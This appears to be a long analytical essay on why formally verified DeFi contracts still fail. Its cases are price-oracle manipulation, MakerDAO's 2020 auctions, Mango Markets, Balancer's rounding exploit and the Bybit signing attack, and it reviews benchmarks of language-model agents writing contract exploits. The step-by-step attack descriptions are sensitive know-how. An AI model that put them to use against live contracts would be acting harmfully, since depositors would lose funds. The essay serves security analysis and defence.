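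The usual defence is to average the price over a period. A flash loan lasts for a single transaction, so the distorted price has no weight in the average. Zhang and colleagues found that developers often skip this and read the pool's current balances directly, because querying the average costs more in fees. Averaging also protects less against an attacker with enough money to hold the price up for longer.

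Like the attack on the coin shop's exchange rate, these attacks required payoff knowledge at every step and no psychological knowledge.

### How often attackers manipulate prices

Zhang and colleagues studied 44 real-world cases from the first half of 2022 in which an outsider could take money from a contract. Attackers took money in 28 of them, and ethical hackers reported the bug for a reward in the other 16. Nine cases were of types that existing automatic tools can look for. Among the remaining 35, price-oracle manipulation was the most common type, with 12 cases, or 34% (the paper's introduction gives 38%, which doesn't match this count). Those 12 are 27% of all 44 cases.

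Zhang and colleagues also examined bugs that auditors had found in public contests, mostly before the contracts went into use. Price manipulation was the rarest type among the 271 bugs that the tools could not detect, accounting for 16 of them (5.9%). Twelve of those 16 were each found by only one auditor. They conclude that price manipulation bugs are unusually hard to find, so many survive the audit and attackers exploit them later. The figures fit that conclusion, although 16 bugs is a small sample for judging difficulty.

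Price manipulation looks less dominant when measured in money. It cost at least $44.8 million in the first half of 2022, while all the thefts in the sample came to about $265 million. The survey also excluded attacks that were carried out by insiders, lured users into traps or involved anything outside the blockchain, so it can't show whether manipulating prices is more common than deceiving people. The sample wasn't limited to contracts with proofs, so the figures don't measure how often attacks succeed against verified contracts.

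### MakerDAO's auctions with one bidder

MakerDAO issues Dai, a digital coin meant to stay worth one dollar. Users borrow Dai by locking up collateral, usually ether, in a vault. If the ether loses too much value, the system auctions it for Dai to cover the debt, and the owner normally gets back whatever is left. Traders called keepers run the bots that bid.

On 12 and 13 March 2020, ether lost more than half its value in 36 hours. So many people tried to use the network that fees rose sharply and transactions arrived late or failed. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reports that the crash triggered 4,447 auctions of collateral from about 1,200 vaults, with only about four keepers active. The keeper run by Maker's own foundation had technical problems and couldn't bid for several hours. Another ran out of Dai. The other two started bidding almost nothing and won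 many of the auctions.

An opinion piece republished by Cryptonewz (2020) cites an analysis of 3,994 liquidations, of which 1,462 gave the ether away for practically nothing, at a cost of $8.3 million. The system ended up about 5.4 million Dai short. It covered the gap by creating and selling 20,980 new MKR, the tokens used to vote on how Maker is run, at the expense of existing holders. In September, MKR holders voted on whether to compensate the vault owners. According to The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020), 38 holders took part, and 65% of the votes were against.

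Maker's contracts were unusual in being a showcase for formal verification. Before the launch, MakerDAO had promised to publish the verification results with the code, and its *Formal Verification* describes the core contracts as fully verified. The proofs are in DappHub's public repository, *k-dss*, whose specification sets out, for each function of each contract, when a call succeeds, what it then does, and when it fails and is reversed. For an auction, such a specification might say that the contract accepts a bid if it arrives in time and beats the previous bid by a set margin. A bid of almost nothing would meet that condition if no one else bid.

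In their description of the code, copied on Ecosyste.ms, the developers state that the system can run independently of others provided that some authority supplies price data. In March 2020 the price data arrived late, but MakerDAO argues that the delay helped vault owners by giving them more time to add collateral. More damage came from the failure of an unstated assumption, roughly that at least two bidders with enough Dai can get a bid onto the blockchain before an auction closes. Maker had earlier made this assumption riskier by cutting the minimum bid duration from three days to ten minutes.

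An engineer could have found the weakness using only the auction rules and a simple payoff argument. A lone bidder pays as little as the rules allow, and seeing this doesn't require estimating how likely a lone bidder is. *Designing and Educating for Congestion*, posted on a forum for smart-contract developers on the day of the crash, compares designing for network congestion to designing for denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker shuts everybody else out. An analysis that assumed a worst-case attacker could delay every rival bid would have shown directly that near-zero bids were possible.

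Constructing the exploit was hardly more difficult. Suppose a batch of ether is worth 5,000 dollars and submitting a bid costs 10 dollars in fees. A bid of almost nothing is profitable on average if it wins more than once in 500 attempts. The bidder doesn't know whether anyone else will bid, but can find out for the 10-dollar fee.

To predict Maker's failure, an analyst had to expect nearly all the keepers to fail together, which mostly meant forecasting what they would be able to do. The foundation's keeper and the one without Dai would have bid but couldn't. An analyst could have estimated the danger from the amount of Dai each keeper held and the number of transactions the network could handle, given that the crash that triggered the auctions would also clog the network. The two keepers who bid almost nothing followed their incentives. The prediction therefore required knowledge of the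 payoffs and a forecast of capacity, but very little psychology.

Finding anyone who made the forecast is harder. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis*, which first appeared in February 2020, explored how falling prices and design weaknesses could bring down lending systems like Maker. But it mainly demonstrated a different attack, in which somebody takes over Maker's voting system and steals $500 million of collateral. The published text includes figures from April 2020, so at least part of it was written after the crash.

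Whether this was an escape depends on whether it was an attack, and MakerDAO found too little evidence to say. The two keepers took other people's ether for next to nothing, but if nobody caused the congestion on purpose, they only made bids that the contract allowed.

Maker later replaced the auctions. ChainSecurity's *Liquidations 2.0*, an audit of the new code, excluded the choice of parameters, such as how long an auction lasts, and left it to a separate team running economic simulations. This division of work is sensible, but the code review alone couldn't have caught a repeat of ten-minute bidding.

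### One exchange's price for Dai

Compound is a lending system in which borrowers put up one digital currency to borrow another. In November 2020 it took its price for Dai from a single exchange, Coinbase Pro. On 26 November that price jumped to $1.30, while Dai stayed near a dollar on most other exchanges.

This hurt people who had borrowed Dai, even though their collateral hadn't lost any value. For example, someone might owe 100 Dai against $150 of collateral, under a rule that the debt may not exceed 75% of the collateral's value, or $112.50. At $1 per Dai the borrower is safe, but at $1.30 the debt counts as $130, and anyone may repay it in exchange for collateral plus an 8% bonus.

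A compensation proposal on the voting site Tally puts the total repaid that day at 85.2 million Dai. The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations* notes that Compound's previous one-day record was $6.3 million. The proposal would have refunded the 8% bonus, about 6.8 million Dai, but Decentralise's *Compound's Reimbursement Proposal Fails* reports that it lost by a wide margin. The bonus probably understates the damage, because someone who repaid one Dai while the feed stood at $1.30 received collateral worth 1.30 × 1.08 = $1.40.

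It is unclear what anyone had proved about Compound by then. Zhang and colleagues mention that its code had been formally verified, but in connection with a separate loss of more than $80 million, caused by a calculation error that nine audits had also missed. A proof of the liquidation rules would have helped only if it included an assumption about the price of Dai. According to Decentralise, many of those who discussed the November losses concluded that the system had worked as designed.

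Compound assumed that the price of Dai on Coinbase Pro would be close to its price everywhere else, and that assumption failed. Discovering that it could fail took a little payoff knowledge, namely where the price came from and how thinly Dai traded there. An attacker would then have had to compare the cost of driving up that price with the gains from repaying other people's loans. Nobody has established that anyone did this. In slides published by the BIS, an organisation of central banks, a presenter raises deliberate manipulation only as a question, alongside a temporary 10% fall in bitcoin at about the same time. Compound's losses are therefore good evidence that the weakness was real, but they don't help much in judging whether anyone could have predicted an attack.

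### Mango Markets, in the market and in court

A trader named Avraham Eisenberg admitted that he caused the losses at Mango Markets on purpose. In October 2022 he bought up MNGO, the platform's own token, on several exchanges, and its price rose by more than 1,300% within minutes, according to BTC-ECHO's *Mango Markets*. He used his inflated tokens as collateral to borrow about $110 million in other currencies, which he did not repay. TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* reports that he later returned $67 million in a settlement with the platform's members.

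The attack on Mango broke the same assumption as the attack on the lender with the pool, but it was not an escape, because nobody appears to have published a formal proof of Mango's contracts. Finding the weakness required noticing that Mango accepted a token so rarely traded that a modest amount of money could move its price. City AM's *Mango Markets judgement raises more questions for smart contract law* argues that the platform should never have accepted the token.

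Eisenberg needed slightly more than the arithmetic in the pool example to construct his attack. Nobody can interrupt an attack that uses a flash loan, but his purchases took minutes. In that time, other owners of MNGO could have sold to him and stopped the price from rising, so he needed some idea of how much they would sell. The offers listed on an exchange indicate part of that amount. This is knowledge of how a market responds, which he could have without understanding any particular trader.

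Anyone who calculated the profit from attacking Mango would have predicted an attack, though perhaps not that the attacker would do so little to hide it. Eisenberg publicly described what he had done as a "highly profitable trading strategy". In April 2024 a Manhattan jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the convictions in May 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025), the judge vacated two convictions, leaving prosecutors able to bring those charges again, and acquitted Eisenberg of the third charge, wire fraud.

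Part of the ruling concerned venue, which required prosecutors to show that some essential part of the crime took place in the court's district. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), they pointed to a contractor's staff in Manhattan who had helped detect the manipulation, and to an investor in Poughkeepsie who had tried and failed to withdraw tokens. The judge held that neither the detection nor the attempted withdrawal was part of what Eisenberg did.

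Wire fraud requires a false statement, and prosecutors argued that Eisenberg made one by pressing a button marked "borrow". DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that the judge disagreed. The judge reasoned that the platform had no terms of service, that nothing showed "borrow" carried a duty to repay, and that the software measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had made no false statement. On this view nobody at Mango was deceived, as one would expect of an attack that relied on payoff knowledge alone.

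The ruling doesn't make such trading lawful in general. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge assessed Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, and Mango's permissive rules didn't excuse those trades. Other people were trading MNGO on those exchanges, and the price could have misled them even if it could not mislead Mango's software. Prosecutors have appealed against the acquittal, arguing that the judge ignored critical evidence.

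### Balancer and the missing fraction

On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer, a system of pools for trading digital currencies, by exploiting the way it rounded numbers. The attack is hard to classify because it depended both on a flaw in the arithmetic and on buying at a false price.

The affected pools held tokens that should trade at a nearly fixed rate, such as different versions of ether. Depositors received shares in the pool, and the contract priced each share by dividing D, its estimate of the pool's total value, by the number of shares. When a trader asked for an exact amount of a token, the contract multiplied that amount by an exchange rate, rounded down, and calculated the payment from the result.

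Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the auditing company OpenZeppelin, give an example from the attack. A request for 17 units at a rate of 1.058 should have counted as 17.99, but the contract rounded it down to 17, so the trader was charged for about 5.5% less than they received. A whole token is usually a quintillion of these units, so the missing fraction makes no noticeable difference to an ordinary trade.

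The attackers therefore made the pools tiny first:

1. They swapped pool shares for nearly all of the tokens in a pool. They didn't need to own any shares, because Balancer lets a trader run up a debt during a batch of swaps and settle it at the end.
2. They repeated a group of three swaps. The first left 18 units of a token in the pool, the second took out 17 of them at too low a price, and the third restored the balances for another round.
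3. Each round lowered D and so made the shares cheaper. The attackers bought back enough cheap shares to settle their debt and kept the remaining tokens.

BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) found that the attackers had calculated the amounts in advance, and reported 25 rounds in one attack. Estimates of the total loss go as high as $128.64 million (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, 2025). BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (February 2026) said that about $45 million had reportedly been recovered.

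Unlike Mango, these pools had been formally verified. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) lists the contract that attackers later exploited among those the company verified. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), published after the attack, explains what the company had proved, including that users' shares never add up to more than the recorded total and that nobody can create new shares without adding assets to the pool. The attack violated neither property. Certora has since identified two properties that would have exposed the flaw. Swapping one token for another and back again should never yield more than the trader started with, and no operation should reduce the value of a share.

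This makes Balancer mainly a case of a missing property, like the login manager that leaked a password through the order of a list. It wasn't strictly an escape, because the attackers didn't need to make any of the proofs' assumptions false. There is some doubt about this, because Certora had also replaced part of the pool's mathematics with a simplified version, which it now says can hide small rounding errors. If the proofs relied on that simplification to rule out harmful rounding, an assumption did fail.

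BlockSec describes the root cause of the Balancer exploit as price manipulation resulting from lost precision, which would put it in the same category as the Mango exploit. That description is accurate, but Mango's price came from other people's trades, while Balancer's was calculated from the pool's own balances using a formula in public code. To see that Mango had lost money, one had to know what MNGO would sell for once the buying stopped. Balancer's depositors ended up with fewer tokens behind each share, which anyone could verify by counting the tokens.

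Balancer therefore belongs with the cases whose discovery and construction needed neither physical knowledge nor knowledge of incentives. An analyst could find the flaw by putting small numbers into the code, and build the attack by searching for a series of swaps that reduces the value of a share. Neither task requires knowing what ether costs or how traders behave. The attackers tuned their swaps for profit, but they did this by choosing amounts that would lose the largest possible fraction, which is also arithmetic. Knowledge of incentives matters only for predicting the attack, and that prediction was trivial once somebody had shown that the attack worked.

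People had come close to discovering the flaw years earlier. OpenZeppelin's *Balancer Contracts Audit*, a review of older Balancer code, warned that rounding didn't always favour the pool and that exploiting this might be profitable under extreme conditions. It rated the problem low severity. A comment in the later code said that rounding would cause no error unless a programmer replaced the function that supplies the scaling factor. In July 2021 programmers began replacing that function in new types of pool to include exchange rates. Brener and colleagues say their company's audits did not cover those pools.

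Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) comes closest to a dated record of someone finding a flaw without building an exploit for it. In October 2021, the company's auditors reported the vulnerability later used in the hack, but in a related type of pool. They couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it there, so they marked its severity as undetermined and recommended more testing. In September 2022, they reviewed the pools that attackers later drained, but that review didn't cover the mathematical library involved.

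Trail of Bits adds that few people in the industry regarded rounding as a serious risk in 2021. Attackers used a rounding flaw to drain Hundred Finance in 2023, then exploited the same flaw in several other systems, including Sonne Finance in 2024. The survey figures date from early 2022, before these thefts, so they may understate how much attackers now steal through arithmetic errors.

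## Finding economic exploits by calculating profit

To foresee how people will manipulate prices or exploit auctions, a defender can go through every sequence of actions the system permits and calculate which one adds most to the actor's balance, instead of reasoning about how a schemer thinks.

*Clockwork Finance* (2021), a paper from Cornell, turns this idea into a definition. The extractable value for a player P in state s is

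EV(P, s) = max (P's balance afterwards − P's balance in s),

where the maximum covers every sequence of transactions P could get onto the blockchain. The state s includes everyone's balances and everything the contracts have stored. The formula contains nothing about P's beliefs or character, so two people with the same accounts and powers have the same extractable value.

Designers of exchanges want traders to profit from price differences, because those trades bring prices back into line, so a positive maximum profit doesn't necessarily mean there is an exploit. An exploit exists only if the maximum exceeds what the designers intended, and they can write that figure into the specification. *Clockwork Finance* also has a test that doesn't need the figure. It calls a new contract ε-composable if adding it raises the maximum by no more than a fraction ε.

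One of its examples is a contract that takes bets on a price. A customer stakes 100 ether against 100 of the contract's own, and collects all 200 if a certain pool contains more ether than tokens at any time before a deadline. Suppose the pool holds 100 ether and 900 tokens, and every trade keeps their product at 90,000. Ignoring fees and other traders, nobody can profit from the pool alone, so the maximum is zero. Once the betting contract exists, a customer with 301 ether can do the following:

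1. Stake 100 ether.
2. Sell the other 201 to the pool, which then holds 301 ether and about 299 tokens.
3. Collect 200 ether from the betting contract.
4. Sell the tokens back to the pool for 201 ether.

The customer ends up with 401 ether. The maximum has risen from 0 to 100, which is everything the betting contract had to lose.

The paper's analysis of this example mistakenly treats the two contracts as safe together if the ether available for trading is no more than the difference between the pool's two holdings, here 800. But selling ether to the pool also takes tokens out, so the holdings meet at 300 each and about 200 ether is enough. The researchers worked this example out by hand, without their software, and the mistake is a good reason to leave the maximising to a machine.

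### Proving a ceiling on profit

The Clockwork Finance software can prove that nobody can extract more than a given amount. It models the player as a miner, who chooses which waiting transactions go into the next block and in what order. A miner can't alter other people's transactions, because their owners have signed them, but can add new ones. The user supplies the starting state, the waiting transactions, a model of each contract, and templates for the transactions the miner may add, with the amounts left blank.

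The researchers built the model of Uniswap, an exchange that runs pools like the one above, from an existing formal proof about its code. They kept every path on which a call succeeds and dropped those on which it fails and is reversed. The model can therefore produce attacks that would fail in practice, but it doesn't miss any that would work. The software removes the false ones by replaying each candidate on a copy of the blockchain, which takes 39 milliseconds on average.

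The user then asks a prover to show that the extractable value is at most zero. The prover returns either a proof or a profitable sequence of transactions, with a formula for the profit in terms of the amounts left blank. For one of the largest known arbitrages between two exchanges, the formula gave a maximum profit of 123 ether, while the trader who carried it out made 76 ether.

The main obstacle is the number of possible orderings, which is 362,880 for nine transactions and more than 3.6 million for ten. The software could explore every order for up to nine relevant transactions, and tried a random 400,000 orders for blocks with more. From a sample of blocks, the researchers estimated that miners could have extracted about $56 million a month from users of three exchanges in early 2021 just by reordering transactions.

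### Searching for profitable trades

Finding an exploit doesn't require a proof that covers every case. *On the Just-In-Time Discovery of Profit-Generating Transactions in DeFi Protocols* (Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2021) describes two search programs, both called DeFiPoser.

The first looks for arbitrage, a round trip through several currencies that ends with more money than it started with. Suppose one unit of A buys 2 of B, one of B buys 3 of C, and one of C buys 0.18 of A. The round trip multiplies the starting amount by 2 × 3 × 0.18 = 1.08. The program replaces each rate by minus its logarithm, here −0.69, −1.10 and 1.71. A round trip is then profitable if its numbers add up to less than zero (about −0.08 here), and a standard algorithm for finding routes through networks can detect such a trip.

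The second program handles trades that don't form a simple loop. Zhou and colleagues described 96 actions on lending and trading platforms as logical formulas. The program uses rules of thumb to discard unpromising sequences of these actions and passes the rest to an automatic theorem prover, which searches for amounts that increase the trader's holding of one chosen currency and leave the others unchanged. Both programs take under seven seconds per block, about half the time Ethereum then took to produce one. Zhou and colleagues estimate that over 150 days the first program would have earned an average of $77,000 a week and the second $29,000. They chose speed over completeness and don't claim that either program finds the best strategy.

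The second program also found a February 2020 attack on the trading platform bZx, worth about $480,000, without a theory of what the attacker was thinking. However, the researchers wrote their list of actions after the attack, so this is better evidence that the program can construct attacks than that it can discover them. The opportunity had been open for 69 days before the attack, so profit alone was a poor guide to when somebody would attack.

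*FlashSyn* (2022) deals with contracts whose formulas are too complicated for this kind of search. It fits a simpler expression to each action and uses these expressions to look for a profitable flash-loan attack. If the search fails because an expression was too inaccurate, the program adds to its data the case that exposed the error and fits the expression again. It takes an average of 555 seconds to produce an attack.

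These programs contain no description of a person, so discovering and constructing economic exploits doesn't in general require reasoning about an attacker's mind. The programmers did know about earlier attacks, though, and that knowledge may have influenced which actions they included.

### Safe settings for a wrong price

A developer can also protect a contract without modelling an attacker. *Safeguarding DeFi Smart Contracts against Oracle Deviations* (2024) presents OVer, a tool that takes a contract's source code, assumes the oracle's price is wrong by up to some amount, and solves for settings that keep the contract safe despite that error.

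For a simple lender the calculation fits on one line. If collateral would really sell for m, the oracle's price is at most (1 + δ)m, and the contract lends a fraction c of the reported value, the lender is safe when

c × (1 + δ) × m ≤ m, that is, when c ≤ 1/(1 + δ).

For example, an error of up to 60% allows loans of up to 62.5%. If somebody can quadruple the price, as in the example of the pool and the lender, the limit is 25%. Real contracts are more complicated, partly because they contain loops. OVer includes a new method for summarising what a loop does.

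The researchers also found that the safeguards in popular contracts were often insufficient and sometimes harmful. For example, some contracts use the price from an hour ago to guard against a malicious price source. If the market falls by 20% during that hour, the old price is 25% too high, even without any manipulation.

### Language models that write exploits

According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), earlier programs for generating exploits relied on hand-made templates or symbolic analysis. Language models can propose attacks that no template covers, and a machine can then check whether each attack makes money.

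*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) introduces a system of this kind called A1. It gives a model tools for reading a contract's code and state, and tells it that a strategy succeeds if it ends with more of the blockchain's own currency than it began with. The model has five attempts to write an attack. After each one, A1 runs the attack on a copy of the blockchain and returns the result, including any error messages.

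In one case, the target contract let anyone take ownership of it. The model's first attempt to create new tokens failed because it lacked permission. On the second attempt, it made itself the owner, but no exchange would buy the tokens. On the third, it redeemed them through the system's own contract and made 2.36 ether.

Gervais and Zhou tested six models on 36 past attacks, and between them the models reproduced 26. On a standard set of 27 attacks, A1 succeeded on 63%, while ItyFuzz, an established program that searches by trying many inputs, succeeded on 37%.

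Anthropic's SCONE-bench, by Xiao, Killian and colleagues, is a larger benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent succeeds if it increases its balance by at least 0.1 ether or the equivalent. Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the contracts attacked after the models' training data ended, exploiting 13 of 20.

They also ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new vulnerabilities, worth $3,694 altogether. The search cost $3,476 with GPT-5, which left an average profit of $109 per exploit. Four days after one of these flaws was discovered, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000, a small case of a profit calculation predicting an attack.

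OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on exploiting flaws that auditors had found, compared with 33% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. Agents did better at draining funds than at finding or repairing flaws. OpenAI attributes this to the explicit goal, since an agent can keep trying until the money is gone. OpenZeppelin (2026), whose business is auditing contracts, objected that at least four of the flaws labelled high severity can't be exploited in practice.

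*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) had much worse results, using 22 attacks that happened after every tested model had been released. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws it was graded on, but none of the five agents asked to exploit the flaws produced a profitable attack in 110 attempts. The conditions differed from those of SCONE-bench, which may explain the apparent contradiction. In SCONE-bench, Xiao and colleagues counted the best of eight attempts and gave each agent a million units of currency to trade with, while Peng and colleagues' agents had to obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. Peng and colleagues have ties to BlockSec, a security company that benefits if human experts remain necessary.

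The test closest to this question covers only price manipulation. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason gave GPT-5.4 twenty past cases from Ethereum. It produced a profitable attack in two cases without guidance, and in fourteen with written guidance they had drawn from the same twenty attacks.

In the failed cases, the agent still identified the weakness. In one, it calculated the profit from each lending market separately and found each too small, while the real attacker had used two contracts to borrow repeatedly and drain several markets together. In another, it chose the right strategy but underestimated the profit and gave up. When Park and Gleason lowered the profit that counted as success from $10,000 to $100, the agent kept trying for longer and succeeded more often. Its mistakes were in arithmetic and planning, and it isn't clear that understanding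 the original attackers better as people would have helped.

These failure rates may already be out of date, because Park and Gleason hadn't yet been able to test Claude Mythos Preview, which reportedly had strong exploit capabilities.

### Why the models don't settle the question

Language models are trained on human writing, which includes detailed accounts of past attacks. When a model exploits a contract, it may have found the attack by calculation, reproduced it from its training data, or imitated human attackers' methods. The profit check doesn't distinguish between these because it tests only the finished attack.

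Memory is the easiest of the three to control for. Of the 26 attacks that A1 reproduced, 23 took place by June 2024, the earliest training cutoff that Gervais and Zhou list. Peng and colleagues estimate that about 36 of EVMbench's 40 sets of code were public before August 2025, and so were probably in the training data of most models tested. The later attacks in SCONE-bench and the new flaws in recent contracts are better evidence, since they can't have been in the models' training data.

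But a new attack can follow a known pattern. The improvement from two successes to fourteen shows how much a model gains from descriptions of earlier attacks. Those descriptions mostly covered mechanisms, such as how sending tokens directly to a vault can inflate its price. That is payoff knowledge, even though a person wrote it down. A model trained on what people have published will also have learned what attackers find tempting and what developers tend to overlook, and none of these experiments removed that knowledge.

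Many of the successes didn't depend on knowledge of incentives either. One of the two new flaws was a missing keyword, which let a function meant only to estimate rewards credit tokens to whoever called it. The other was a missing check on who could collect fees. Both are coding errors that took neither physical knowledge nor knowledge of incentives to find.

A cleaner experiment would give the same profit check to a system trained only on code and transaction records, though even code contains comments and names that people chose. DeFiPoser and FlashSyn are much less capable than the language models, but until somebody runs this experiment they are better evidence, because anyone can inspect what their programmers put in.

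### Missing actions and unknown prices

People have to specify which actions a program tries. DeFiPoser's 96 actions came from its developers, and Clockwork Finance only adds transactions that fit the user's templates. Its simplified model of MakerDAO leaves out the auctions. The paper mentions that congestion or collusion could let a bidder take collateral without paying off an equivalent debt, but the model assumes this never happens. An upper limit on profit calculated from that model would not have accounted for the near-zero bids of March 2020.

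One reply is to take the actions from the code, since anybody may call a contract's public functions. Clockwork Finance suggests that, with enough computing power, its software could consider every interaction with the contracts it is given, except transactions that create new contracts. The exception matters because an attacker can write a contract to break others, such as one that bribes miners to order transactions in a certain way. A developer's contract may therefore become unsafe because of another contract written later. To cover such attacks, the software would need more programs to search through, which knowing more about people would not supply. The reply fails for actions outside the blockchain, such as telephoning an employee, because they are not functions of any contract.

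Profit also depends on prices. A1 converts whatever an attack yields into ether or its equivalent at the rates on the blockchain's own exchanges, which works if those exchanges will buy it. An attacker who has bet in another market that a token's price will fall can profit from an attack that loses money on the blockchain, and a program that uses only blockchain data will miss that profit.

A developer can use worst-case prices, as OVer does, and require the contract to be safe for every price within a range, but a wider range means smaller loans. The developer also has to choose the range, either from past errors or from what it would cost to push the price further, which is another profit calculation.

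### Other participants, and attackers who don't want money

A third limit is that other players' actions can change the profit. *Clockwork Finance* gives the example of a transaction that earns a miner 1 ether now but would earn 10 if another player first changed a certain contract. Whether the miner should wait depends on what that player will do. The paper considers it unrealistic to know everyone else's strategy, so its maximum applies only to the current state.

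A defender can avoid this forecast by assuming worst-case participants, which means letting the program choose everybody else's actions too. In the example, the maximum is then 10 ether. Taken literally, this assumption goes too far, because it lets the other participants give the attacker all their money. It works better if the defender measures how much a depositor who does nothing can lose, whatever everybody else does, instead of how much the attacker can gain. The defender can prove the answer without predicting anyone's behaviour. The attacker has a harder problem because his actual profit depends on how people respond, as Eisenberg's did, whereas a defender of Mango could have assumed that no other owner of MNGO would sell.

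Assuming worst-case participants is less useful when a system needs other people to act. A program that is allowed to assume that no rivals will bid will rightly reject MakerDAO's auctions, but it will also reject an auction that would normally attract hundreds of bidders. Somebody has to estimate how many bidders will turn up to decide which auctions are safe enough.

Finally, some attackers want disruption or political effect instead of money. *Clockwork Finance* deliberately excludes them, classifying attacks without financial gain as traditional exploits, not economic ones. The simplest way to find such attacks is to maximise something other than profit, such as other users' losses or the time for which nobody can withdraw. A search for damage would find the purchase of 200 tokens in the pool-and-lender example, which a search for profit would reject as unprofitable.

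A program could also calculate the most damage a saboteur could do for each amount he might be willing to lose. It could not work out from the contract's rules how much a real saboteur would be willing to lose, or whether he would rather freeze a charity's funds on the day of an appeal than cause a larger financial loss to a little-known lender. Predicting which target he would choose takes psychological knowledge, but a defender who can protect both doesn't need to predict it.

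## Attacks that go through people

A program that tests every function of a contract will not find an attack that begins with a phone call to an employee. Yet many verified systems leave their most important decisions to people. A shared wallet pays out when enough of its owners sign, and a software project publishes whatever its maintainers accept. Cryptography can show that a key signed a message, but not that the key's holder read the message, understood it or wanted its effects.

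A proof about such a system usually goes no further than the keys. For a wallet that needs three approvals, the theorem might be

the wallet pays → at least three owners' keys signed the payment,

while the owners care about

the wallet pays → at least three owners knowingly agreed to the payment.

The second statement follows from the first only if we also assume, as a domain hypothesis, that whoever holds a key, merges code or approves a payment does so knowingly and honestly. This assumption is false if a signer has been bribed, or if an honest signer approves something other than what they think they are approving. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than a billion dollars because honest signers made that mistake.

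### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025 thieves took over $1.4 billion from Bybit, including 401,347 ether. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, call it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. The money was in a cold wallet, which an exchange keeps apart from the accounts it uses every day. Bybit had set up this wallet, a contract made by Safe, to pay out only after three of its owners approved. The signers prepared each payment on Safe's website and approved it on a hardware wallet, a device that stores a key and signs with it.

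The attack began at Safe. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), Safe said that the attackers got into a developer's Mac on 4 February, when the developer downloaded what looked like a stock-investment simulator. Few other employees had the same access. The attackers stole session tokens, which show a cloud service that a user has already logged in, and so avoided the second login check. Safe thought social engineering was the likely reason for the download. How the attackers persuaded the developer is unclear, partly because they deleted the malware and the machine's command history, according to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*.

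They then changed a script on Safe's website. The security firm Sygnia, whose findings appear in DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*, traced the malicious code to Safe and found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems. According to Rivas and colleagues, the script worked like this:

1. It checked whether the person signing was acting for Bybit's wallet. For everybody else, the website worked normally.
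2. It saved a copy of the payment the signer wanted to make.
3. It sent a different transaction to the signer's device.
4. Once the signer had approved that transaction, it put the details of the original payment back beside the new signature and passed both on for the other signers to see.

Accounts of what the signers saw rely partly on inference. Rivas and colleagues conclude from the last step that the website showed the intended payment throughout, and BlockSec (2026) gives the same account. The hardware wallets received the real transaction, but in a form that people can't easily read. Some devices show only a code that stands for the whole message. Better ones list each field, and on those the clearest warning would have been a 1 instead of a 0 in the "operation" field.

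That 1 stands for a delegatecall, an instruction that runs another contract's code as if it were the wallet's own, so that code can change the wallet's stored data. A Safe wallet consists of two contracts. One holds the money and stores the address of the other, which contains the code. The attackers had written a contract with a function called "transfer", which takes the same inputs as an ordinary token transfer but moves no tokens. It writes the "recipient" over the first item in the wallet's storage, which is the address of the wallet's code. Bybit's signers therefore approved a transfer of zero tokens that replaced their wallet's code with the attackers'. The attackers submitted the signed transaction themselves, as Safe's contracts allow anyone to do, and emptied the wallet.

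Even a signer who noticed the 1, which marks a delegatecall, might have approved the transaction, because Bybit had used a similar-looking delegatecall for a genuine token transfer on 14 January.

The theft relied on two deceptions that required very different amounts of psychological knowledge. The attackers reached the developer with a story, which had to make a particular kind of person run a stranger's code. They only had to show the signers the payment they had asked for, which would fool almost anyone.

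### Proofs about Safe's contracts

Engineers had formally verified parts of Safe's contracts, though perhaps not the version Bybit used. The Safe Foundation's list of audits marks the one for version 1.0.0 as formal verification. According to documentation from Gnosis, under whose name Safe started, the specialist firm Runtime Verification did that work, and another firm reviewed versions 1.1.1 and 1.2.0.

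Later work was more relevant to the attack. A log of changes to Safe's code from June 2023, on the code-testing site Coveralls (2023), includes the entries "Add an invariant for singleton address" and "Add an optimistic assumption about DELEGATECALL". The singleton is the contract that contains a wallet's code, so the invariant concerned the same address that the attackers overwrote. The log gives only titles, but the entry about delegatecalls also updates a rule that the wallet's transaction counter should never go down. A delegatecall can overwrite both the counter and the address, so the optimistic assumption was presumably that delegatecalls leave such data alone. If the invariant relied on it too, the proof did not cover the attack on Bybit, which used a delegatecall to overwrite the address.

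An analyst doesn't need insight into people to see that this assumption can fail. The behaviour of a delegatecall is documented and Safe's code is public, so they could work out that three signatures are enough to replace a wallet's code. But they couldn't learn from the documentation or the code whether three signers would ever do that by mistake.

Certora's *Safe v1.5.0* (2025) describes a further round of verification and auditing, which covered more than 40 contracts and ended on 14 January 2025. According to Coveralls (2025), Safe added the resulting rules to its code two days later, five weeks before the theft. Bybit was already making transfers from its wallet by then, so it was probably running an older version.

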